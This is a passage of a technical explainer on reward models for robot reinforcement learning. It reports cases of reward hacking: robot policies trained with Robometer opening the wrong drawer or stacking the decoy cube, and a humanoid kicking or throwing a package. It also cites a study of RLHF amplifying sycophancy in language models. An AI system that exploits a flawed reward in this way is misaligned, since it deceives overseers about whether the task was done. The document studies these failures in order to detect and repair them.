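Luo and colleagues then ran the policies without further training on a real arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and each row for a trained policy combines three training runs.

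| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After Robometer training, the robot opened the wrong drawer more often than it completed the task. Wrong-object failures differed by 14.2 points between the two trained groups, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Measured success rose by 6.7 points after Robometer training, but the margin of error was 9.2, so the hardware trials alone don't establish that success improved.

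### Why the usual checks pass

In the simulated drawer task, Robometer separated successes from failures, and the success rate rose during training. A team might trust a reward model based on those two results.

The usual measure of separation is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures.

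The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common each one is:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}$$

Here λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, which was 72 of 424, or 0.17. Robometer separated successes from these failures with an AUROC of 0.539 and from the other 352 with an AUROC of 0.914, so its overall AUROC was 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

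The second check passes because success does rise. It rose about 4 points less than in the control runs, but a team that relies on a learned reward usually has no control runs to compare against.

To find out why Robometer made this mistake, Luo and colleagues changed the instruction and scored the same videos again. They used 3,584 attempts from the starting policy and six trained policies.

| Instruction | Mean score when the robot opened the middle drawer | Mean score when it opened only the upper drawer |
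| --- | --- | --- |
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer clearly distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But its scores for opening the middle drawer went up when the instruction named the top drawer. RoboReward-8B's grades for opening the middle drawer were also slightly higher with that instruction.

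Robometer's training included videos paired with instructions for other tasks. Those tasks often involve a different action or scene, so a model can reject many of the pairs without working out which object the instruction means. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene. Liang and colleagues similarly conclude that a success detector can reject a wrong object only if its training included wrong-object failures or if it connects the instruction to the right object.

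### Deriving the reweighting rule

An outcome can become more common during training even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than the behavior it replaces. This condition has an exact mathematical form when training uses a KL penalty.

With $\pi_0$ again as the starting policy and r(τ) as a trajectory's score, the quantity that training maximizes is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau)-\beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

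Written in full, the solution given earlier is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_\tau \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for the score:

$$r(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}+\beta\log Z$$

Substituting this into *J* cancels the terms that contain $\pi_0$ and leaves

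$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when π equals $\pi_\beta$, so only $\pi_\beta$ attains the maximum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains essentially the same proof. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a belief update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

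Adding up the probabilities of all trajectories with the same kind of outcome, *c*, gives that outcome's new share:

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{M_c}{M}$$

$M_c$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's attempts with outcome *c*, and *M* is the average over all its attempts. When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to 1 + r/β. The new share is then approximately

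$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left(1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the mean score for that outcome and $\bar r$ is the mean for all attempts. Under weak optimization, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. They also show that comparing mean scores may not be enough under strong optimization, because rare responses with extremely high scores can make a behavior more common even if its mean score is low.

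### Working through the drawer numbers

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures. The overall mean was 0.32, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for other failures. Successes and wrong-object failures both score well above the overall mean, so the rule predicts that they will both become more frequent.

To estimate by how much, suppose every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score, and set 1/β to 2:

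| Outcome | Share before | Score | Multiplier, $e^{2r}$ | Share × multiplier | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

The products add up to 2.08, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Success rises by about 13 points and wrong-object failures by about 9, and nearly all of this increase comes from a drop in other failures. The value of 1/β is illustrative, so the close match with the measured increases of 10.2 and 10.9 isn't an independent test of the rule.

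In this simplified example, stronger optimization would eventually solve the problem. At 1/β = 10, the shares would be 61% success and 37% wrong-object failures, with few other failures left to replace. Successes would then start to displace wrong-object failures because successes score slightly higher. At 1/β = 50, wrong-object failures would fall to about 16%.

Real scores vary within each outcome, so this correction may never happen. Luo and colleagues also trained a second starting policy, which had already been trained with both reward models, on another cabinet layout. Its wrong-object failures had a mean score of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for its successes. Across 20,992 test attempts by this policy and the versions trained from it, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures, so training that favored the highest scores more strongly would favor opening the wrong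 drawer.

Robometer training still raised this policy's success rate by 8.4 percentage points and its wrong-object failure rate by 3.8. Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Among 2,560 pairs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. These counts are consistent with the rule, under which both outcomes grew mainly by replacing low-scoring failures.

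They also applied the rule to the individual scores of each starting policy's 512 attempts, choosing β to match the rise in reward from training. For the first policy, the rule predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the increases measured over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For the second, it predicted the rise in wrong-object failures almost exactly but only half the rise in success. The rule only changes how often existing behaviors occur, so it can't account for any new ones that training produces.

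A simpler kind of training fits the formula better. Like DSRL, it changes only the policy's noise, by learning which of 24 sequences to use. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. Some runs optimized strongly enough for success to fall. In one, wrong-object failures in 64 drawer attempts rose from 8 to 54, but successes fell from 12 to 4, which a team tracking the success rate would have noticed.

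### Predicting the result of a stacking task

Luo and colleagues tested the rule in advance on a task with two cubes. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy, which was either a similar red or blue. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. If the cubes swapped places, it usually stacked the other one.

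On this task, the policy chooses between two positions, A and B, so decoy stacks mainly replace target stacks. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores of those two outcomes, and low-scoring attempts that stack nothing don't matter. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from B, whichever cube it was. With the similar red decoy, the effect of position on the score was larger than the effect of which cube was stacked.

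| Target's position | Decoy | Mean score for decoy stacks | Mean score for target stacks | Predicted effect on decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Similar red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| B | Similar red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| A | Similar red or blue | About 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the last arrangement, the same policy trained with both decoys. Robometer scored blue decoy stacks very low, which made A the better choice on average, and the policy then chose A even when the decoy was red. Training on the simulator's success signal eliminated decoy stacks in all three arrangements.

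Success rose to 88% and 84% in the two arrangements where decoy stacks disappeared. So just swapping the two cubes made the same reward model look excellent or badly flawed. A test with only one arrangement could easily have missed the problem.

### A check before training

A team can apply the rule as a check using only the starting policy. The team collects one set of attempts from that policy, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the reward model. The reward fails the check if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they could replace. The comparison group is all attempts on the drawer task and target stacks on the stacking task.

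Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts for each check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check was correct for all nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward they tested, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. The nine results cover only two simulated tasks and three starting policies, so they aren't nine independent confirmations.

The difference in mean scores also correlated more strongly than AUROC with the later change in wrong-object failures. In the drawer experiments that chose among noise sequences, its correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

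On video of the real robot before reinforcement learning, Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall. The check would therefore have given a reason not to use Robometer. However, the video included only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes, and Luo and colleagues calculated the means after the hardware trials.

A simulator can label the outcomes automatically, but on a real robot a person has to watch the videos. A few hundred labels are manageable, but a method that uses this check on hardware is no longer free of human labels. Someone also has to define the wrong-object failure beforehand, so the check will miss any exploit nobody thought to look for. If the starting policy never makes the mistake, there are no scores to compare.

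If Luo and colleagues had compared decoy stacks with all attempts on the stacking task, the check would have given false warnings in both arrangements where training eliminated the decoy stacks. In the arrangement with the target at B, for example, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. To interpret the scores, a team therefore needs to know something about how its policy chooses between objects.

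### Putting the other objects back

A reward that fails the check needs to be changed so that the robot no longer earns reward for moving the wrong object. Luo and colleagues did this by changing the images that Robometer receives. After each attempt, software loads the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames and returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. It leaves the robot and the named object where they were, then renders the frames again. Robometer scores the new images with the original instruction.

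If the instruction names the red cube but the robot puts the blue one in the bowl, the new images show the blue cube back on the table and the bowl empty. If the robot puts the red cube in the bowl, the new images still show it there.

On the drawer task, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. The revised reward therefore passed the check. Training with it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's reward. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, the revised reward reduced them to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the drawer policies trained with the revised reward had a wrong-object rate of 10.8% and a success rate of 18.3%.

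Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. Two simpler repairs also failed:

- Giving no reward if an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm reduced drawer successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 original successes, so the rule removed the reward from nearly all of them.
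- Subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the requested instruction made the ranking worse. A success then outscored a wrong-object failure in only about 19% of comparisons.

Another option is to train a separate success classifier for the task. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator had labeled. When they used it as the reward for the second starting policy, success rose by 15.8 points without an increase in wrong-object failures. On a real robot, people would probably have to supply those labels.

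Resetting the objects needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and redraw each moment of an attempt. The policies in the hardware trials trained only in simulation, so the trials don't show how to repair the reward for a robot that trains in the real world. Resetting also requires knowing which objects the instruction names, which is simple for a cabinet with three drawers but harder for an instruction such as "clear the table".

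The reset also hides side effects. A robot that opens both drawers gets the same credit as one that opens only the middle drawer, because the upper drawer is back in place when Robometer scores the attempt. If the robot knocked over a glass while reaching for the red cube, the glass would be upright again in the new images.

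## Comparison with hand-written rewards and rewards learned from people

In the drawer experiment, training on how far the middle drawer had opened caused fewer wrong-object failures than training on either reward model. This hand-written reward worked because the simulator provides every drawer's exact position. Other alternatives to a generated reward include reward code that a language model writes and judgments from people who watch the robot.

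### Writing the reward by hand

Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks, comes with hand-written dense rewards. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), which updated the benchmark, the simulator describes each moment with 39 numbers. They give the gripper's position and opening and the positions and orientations of up to two objects, both now and one step earlier, plus the position of the goal. In the same style, a reward for the cube task might be

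$$r = \begin{cases}10 & \text{if } \|c-b\| < 0.03 \text{ and the gripper is open}\\[1ex] e^{-5\|h-c\|} + 3H\,e^{-5\|c-b\|} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *h*, *c* and *b* are the positions, in meters, of the gripper, the red cube and the cube's intended place in the bowl. *H* is 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise.

| Moment | Gripper to cube | Cube to bowl | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
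| Start | 30 cm | 30 cm | 0.22 |
| Cube grasped | 0 cm | 30 cm | 1.67 |
| Halfway to the bowl | 0 cm | 15 cm | 2.42 |
| Just above the bowl | 0 cm | 5 cm | 3.34 |
| Cube released in the bowl | 0 cm | 0 cm | 10 |

This formula is easy to inspect. Anyone who thinks 3 cm is too strict can find that number and change it, which isn't possible with the weights of a reward model. The formula also can't measure the wrong cube, because *c* is always the position of the red one. But if success ended the episode, the robot would earn more reward by hovering just above the bowl for four steps than by finishing, so every episode needs a fixed length.

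The formula depends on exact positions, which a real robot has to estimate. Suppose a camera system places the cube 4 cm too far to the left. The first term is 1.00 when the gripper is 4 cm left of the cube, where it would close on nothing, and only 0.82 when the gripper is at the cube. A cube in exactly the right place would also fail the 3 cm success test. A towel doesn't have a single position to estimate.

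Experts make mistakes in these formulas too. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) says that users reported problems with Meta-World's original rewards and that the developers rewrote many of them. *Meta-World+* found that researchers then compared algorithms trained on different versions of the rewards and drew wrong conclusions about which algorithm was better. The benchmark now offers both versions, so researchers can state which one they used.

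A hand-written reward can also reinforce the wrong behavior, as it did for the simulated cyclist that rode in circles. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot. The instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The paper reports that hand-written and automatically written rewards led the robot to kick or throw the package, but it is inconsistent about whether the robot delivered the package under the hand-written reward. The researchers wrote the instruction themselves because the benchmark didn't have one, so the original reward's designers may never have meant to rule out throwing.

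### Reward code written by a language model

Eureka automates writing the reward formula. A language model receives the simulator's source code and a task description, and writes several candidate reward functions. Software trains a policy on each candidate and sends the model a summary of the training statistics, which it uses to write better candidates. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Text2Reward, another early system, used people's feedback to guide its revisions and matched or outperformed expert rewards on most of 17 tasks.

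Eureka also involves human work. To compare candidate reward functions, it needs a fitness function, which *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes as implicitly dependent on pre-existing elements. In a simulator, a person has usually written the test for success.

The search also takes a lot of computation. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes that methods like Eureka need many complete training runs. Eureka tries 16 candidates per round by default. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues trained each of their candidates for 50 million steps on tabletop tasks, which would take a real robot 58 days at ten actions per second. The search is therefore practical only in a simulator, where the code can also use exact object positions.

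Newer systems change how the search works. *RF-Agent* (2026) organizes it as a tree, and *R^2E* (2026) divides the work among several roles. Reward Design Agent (RDA), by Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, adds a VLM that analyzes video of the trained robot. Video shows whether the robot pushes a package or throws it, while Eureka's statistics can look the same in both cases.

RDA first splits the instruction into stages and writes a reward with one term for each. After training, the VLM scores each stage from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. In one round, the humanoid moved the package by leaning its torso against it. The VLM gave 0.5 for hand contact, and RDA rewrote the code to multiply the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If those values are 0.9 and 0.1, the new code multiplies the reward by 0.1, whereas averaging them would multiply it by 0.5.

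| Reward | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | Slightly above RDA | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

GPT-4.1 rated alignment, which is how well videos of the robot match the instruction. RDA used GPT-5 to make similar judgments when choosing among its rewards. The two models may make the same mistakes, and no person checked the ratings. The success figures come from the simulator, so they don't have this problem.

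RDA uses its VLM more safely than a system that takes a reward from a VLM at every step. In RDA, the VLM judges a few dozen trained policies, and the policies train on rewards computed by ordinary code, so they have far fewer chances to learn behavior that the VLM overrates. The search can still favor a reward whose policy only looks good on video.

### Rewards from people's judgments

Many methods that learn rewards from people build on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). People choose the better of two recordings of behavior. A network learns a reward that agrees with their choices, and the policy trains on that reward. RL-VLM-F follows the same steps with a VLM in place of the person.

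Comparisons don't require exact positions or a definition of success, but they take time. At ten seconds per pair, a person would need 1.5 to 56 hours to label as many pairs as RL-VLM-F used for one task. Xu and colleagues note that preference-based methods also usually need more feedback during training or when the task changes.

A shared collection of human judgments can spread the labeling work over many tasks. Robometer's training data, for example, includes human scores from RoboArena. A new task then needs no new judgments, but the reward model may misjudge behavior that the collection doesn't cover.

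Success labels are quicker to give, but they contain little information about the attempt. A robot learned to fold shorts better with SARM2's dense reward than with a person's success flag, probably because the flag gave no credit for partial progress.

Lee and colleagues compared rewards from a person with rewards from RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on a real WidowX arm. They used DSRL to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, training for 6,000 steps on each of two tasks with one reward at the end of each attempt. The person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while each model gave a grade from 1 to 5. Neither model received further training for these tasks.

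| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. RoboReward clearly did better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, with 26 successes in 40 trials compared with 11. The person's reward produced 33, but its advantage over RoboReward could be due to chance. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the reward's source from that of its format, because only the models could give partial credit.

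RoboReward saved little labeling work in this experiment. Attempts lasted at most 70 steps, so the person judged at least 86 per task, which takes a few minutes at a few seconds each. Someone who has to reset the scene between attempts can easily label them too. Automatic scores save much more work when the robot can reset the scene itself or when a team wants to grade thousands of old recordings.

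In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate versions of their reward model produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This result supports testing a reward model on recordings before using it. But their measure of accuracy averages over all attempts, so it could miss a specific weakness such as the wrong-drawer error in CriticHack.

### Replacing exact positions with images

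Kim and colleagues tested whether REDS, which scores progress by stage, could replace Meta-World's hand-written rewards on eight tasks. REDS learned from 50 demonstrations, which the benchmark's code had divided into stages, and from imperfect attempts the robot made during a preliminary run of 100,000 steps. After that, it needed only camera images, while the hand-written rewards use object positions.

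Policies trained with REDS did better than those trained with the hand-written rewards on some of the tasks, including opening a drawer and pushing an object. The results are learning curves averaged over four runs. They don't count the preliminary run, which the hand-written rewards didn't need.

REDS didn't achieve this by copying the hand-written rewards closely. Kim and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between the two on four of the tasks, using the formula

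$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the rewards after a correction for differences that don't affect the best policy. The distances ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, which correspond to correlations between about 0.56 and 0.42. Pushing had the lowest correlation, yet it was one of the tasks on which REDS trained the better policy. A hand-written reward is therefore a useful reference, but disagreeing with it doesn't always make a reward worse.

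TimeRewarder also outperformed Meta-World's hand-written rewards on most tasks, but STDR performed much worse than a hand-written reward when a robot had to pick up a cube.

The real table-leg task had no hand-written dense reward to compare with. After the same amount of practice, the robot completed an average of 1.25 stages with VIPER, which rewards behavior that a video-prediction model rates as likely, and 2.45 with REDS. Most of the gain with REDS therefore came from the reward rather than from practice alone.

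REDS can also transfer to related tasks. Kim and colleagues trained one version on opening a door and on opening and closing a drawer, then used it to teach robots to close a door and a window. Given only new descriptions of the stages in those tasks, it worked about as well as versions trained on them, or better.

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written rewards as training labels. Its model takes two camera images and a task description and outputs a score. DINOv3, a pretrained image model with 21 million parameters, turns the images into features, and a small network learns to score them. The network trains on pairs of moments with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. In each pair, the moment with the higher hand-written reward counts as better.

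Labeling trajectories with a simulator's hand-written reward avoids two problems with elapsed-time labels. A pause gets no credit, because the hand-written reward doesn't rise when nothing moves. The simulator can also label clumsy or random behavior, which demonstrations rarely contain. Krack and colleagues collected 770 trajectories from 24 simulated tasks, some from skilled policies and some from random actions.

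On new recordings of the same tasks, the model correctly ordered more than 80% of pairs whose rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range. It did worse on some pairs with larger differences. An object that has just slipped from the gripper can look almost the same as one the gripper still holds, even though the hand-written reward changes sharply.

The model transferred poorly to closing a drawer, a task it hadn't seen in training. It ordered only 51% of pairs correctly, compared with 93% on the training tasks. Part of the drop comes from the drawer task's hand-written reward, which is nearly always 0 until the robot succeeds, while the model rewards partial progress. On skilled attempts alone, Kendall's τ fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72. In one skilled attempt, the predicted reward fell while the robot moved away from the drawer, then peaked when the robot closed it. Krack and colleagues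 point out that a reward model trained on that skilled policy's attempts would instead encourage the robot to move away first.

Krack and colleagues then trained policies on eight of the original tasks, using the model's score as a potential and the simulator's success signal as the true reward. For most of the tasks, the success signal alone wasn't enough, and training required either this reward or the hand-written dense one. No policy learned the assembly task with any of the three rewards. The policies received exact object positions, so the experiment tests whether images can replace positions in the reward but not in the whole system. On a real robot, Krack and colleagues examined the scores for picking up a cube but didn't train a policy.

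Rewarding DINO is also small enough to score every step with a reasonable amount of computation. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues see the computation required as a major obstacle for larger reward models, since a simulator may run thousands of attempts in parallel.

### Learning a formula from five demonstrations

Like Eureka, Xu and colleagues' FLORA produces readable code, but it doesn't need a simulator. Someone first identifies the gripper, the object and the target in a reference image, which takes about a minute for each type of task. Software then tracks points on all three through the video. GPT-4.1 divides five demonstrations into stages and writes programs that calculate progress from the tracked points. A numerical search then adjusts the thresholds and weights in each program.

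Eureka tests each candidate reward program by training a policy, while FLORA tests its candidates on the demonstrations. A good program identifies the same stages as GPT-4.1, gives scores that rise over time, and rarely produces a negative reward. The search takes one to eight hours per task. GPT-4.1's stage labels were correct 84.7% of the time, and replacing them with human labels moderately improved the results.

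On eight Meta-World tasks, Xu and colleagues used FLORA to rank successful, partly successful and random attempts. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking from the hand-written rewards, compared with 0.53 for ReWiND. When they replaced FLORA's program with a neural network that used the same tracked points, the scores' correlation with time rose from 0.97 to 0.99. But the ranking correlation fell to 0.60, because the network had learned how a demonstration unfolds without learning to recognize a failure.

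Xu and colleagues also trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 20 test trials for each result:

| Task and training time | Sparse reward | ReWiND | FLORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a box, 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Insert a peg, 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Unscrew a light bulb, 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

ReWiND caught up with FLORA on the first two tasks after 40 minutes. FLORA's larger advantage was in reusing the same reward when the scene changed. On two new boxes, FLORA's policies succeeded in 18 and 17 of 20 trials after 30 minutes of training, while ReWiND's never succeeded. After the camera moved by nearly 45 degrees, FLORA's policies succeeded in 15 trials and ReWiND's in 2. Tracked points probably help because the distance between a gripper and a lid doesn't depend on the lid's color.

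FLORA adds its score to a success signal through potential-based shaping and gives a bonus each time the robot passes a new level of progress. The robot keeps these bonuses even if it later drops the object. Xu and colleagues prove that these additions don't change which policies are best, and they claim that the method eliminates reward hacking. That claim is too strong because the guarantee holds only if software takes the bonuses back when an episode ends, which would undo the lasting credit they are meant to provide. The proof also can't correct a false success signal.

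FLORA's reward works poorly when the robot needs to undo some of its progress. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it partway out and try again, but FLORA penalizes the withdrawal. FLORA can also lose track of objects that the camera can't see.

### Choosing a reward

| Approach | Human input that remains | State information needed | What a new task requires | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
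| Hand-written formula | Formula, tuning and success test | Exact object positions | A new formula | Leaves out something the designer wanted |
| Code from a language model | Description, simulator and success test; sometimes feedback | Exact simulator state | A new search with many training runs | Robot reaches the goal in an unintended way |
| Human success labels | A judgment of every attempt | None | New labels | Too little guidance before the first success |
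| Human preferences | Hundreds or thousands of comparisons | None | New comparisons, or a broad shared collection | Misjudges behavior that people never compared |
| REDS | Demonstrations, stage labels and stage descriptions | None after training | New descriptions if the task is similar | Confuses stages that look alike |
| Rewarding DINO | Hand-written rewards for the training tasks; a description | None after training | A description, with unreliable results | Orders moments wrongly on unfamiliar tasks |
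| FLORA | Five demonstrations, marked objects and a success signal | Tracked points from a camera | Five demonstrations; none for a new version of the same task | Penalizes necessary backward steps |
| General-purpose reward model, such as Robometer | A description; demonstrations and human scores in the training data | None | A description | Rewards the right action on the wrong object |

Hand-written formulas and code from a language model are the easiest to inspect. FLORA's program is also readable, though an error in the tracked points won't be visible in the code. People have to find mistakes in the other learned rewards by testing the scores on recordings.

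A general-purpose reward model is usually the best choice for filtering a large set of recordings, and it needs only a task description. Robometer and several other models filtered recordings well in RRM-Bench-1K.

Detecting success during practice requires more accuracy, because a false alarm rewards the robot and ends the attempt. A programmed test works well in a simulator. With a real robot, a person who is already resetting the scene can label the attempts, and those labels can later train a classifier for that task.

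For step-by-step training in a simulator, reward code written by a person or a language model is fast and can use exact positions. Someone should still watch the trained robot, because the success rate alone won't show whether the robot throws a package. On a real robot, the results favor a reward fitted to the task, such as FLORA or REDS. Adding this reward to a separate success signal through potential-based shaping limits the damage from wrong progress scores, provided the potential returns to zero when the episode ends.
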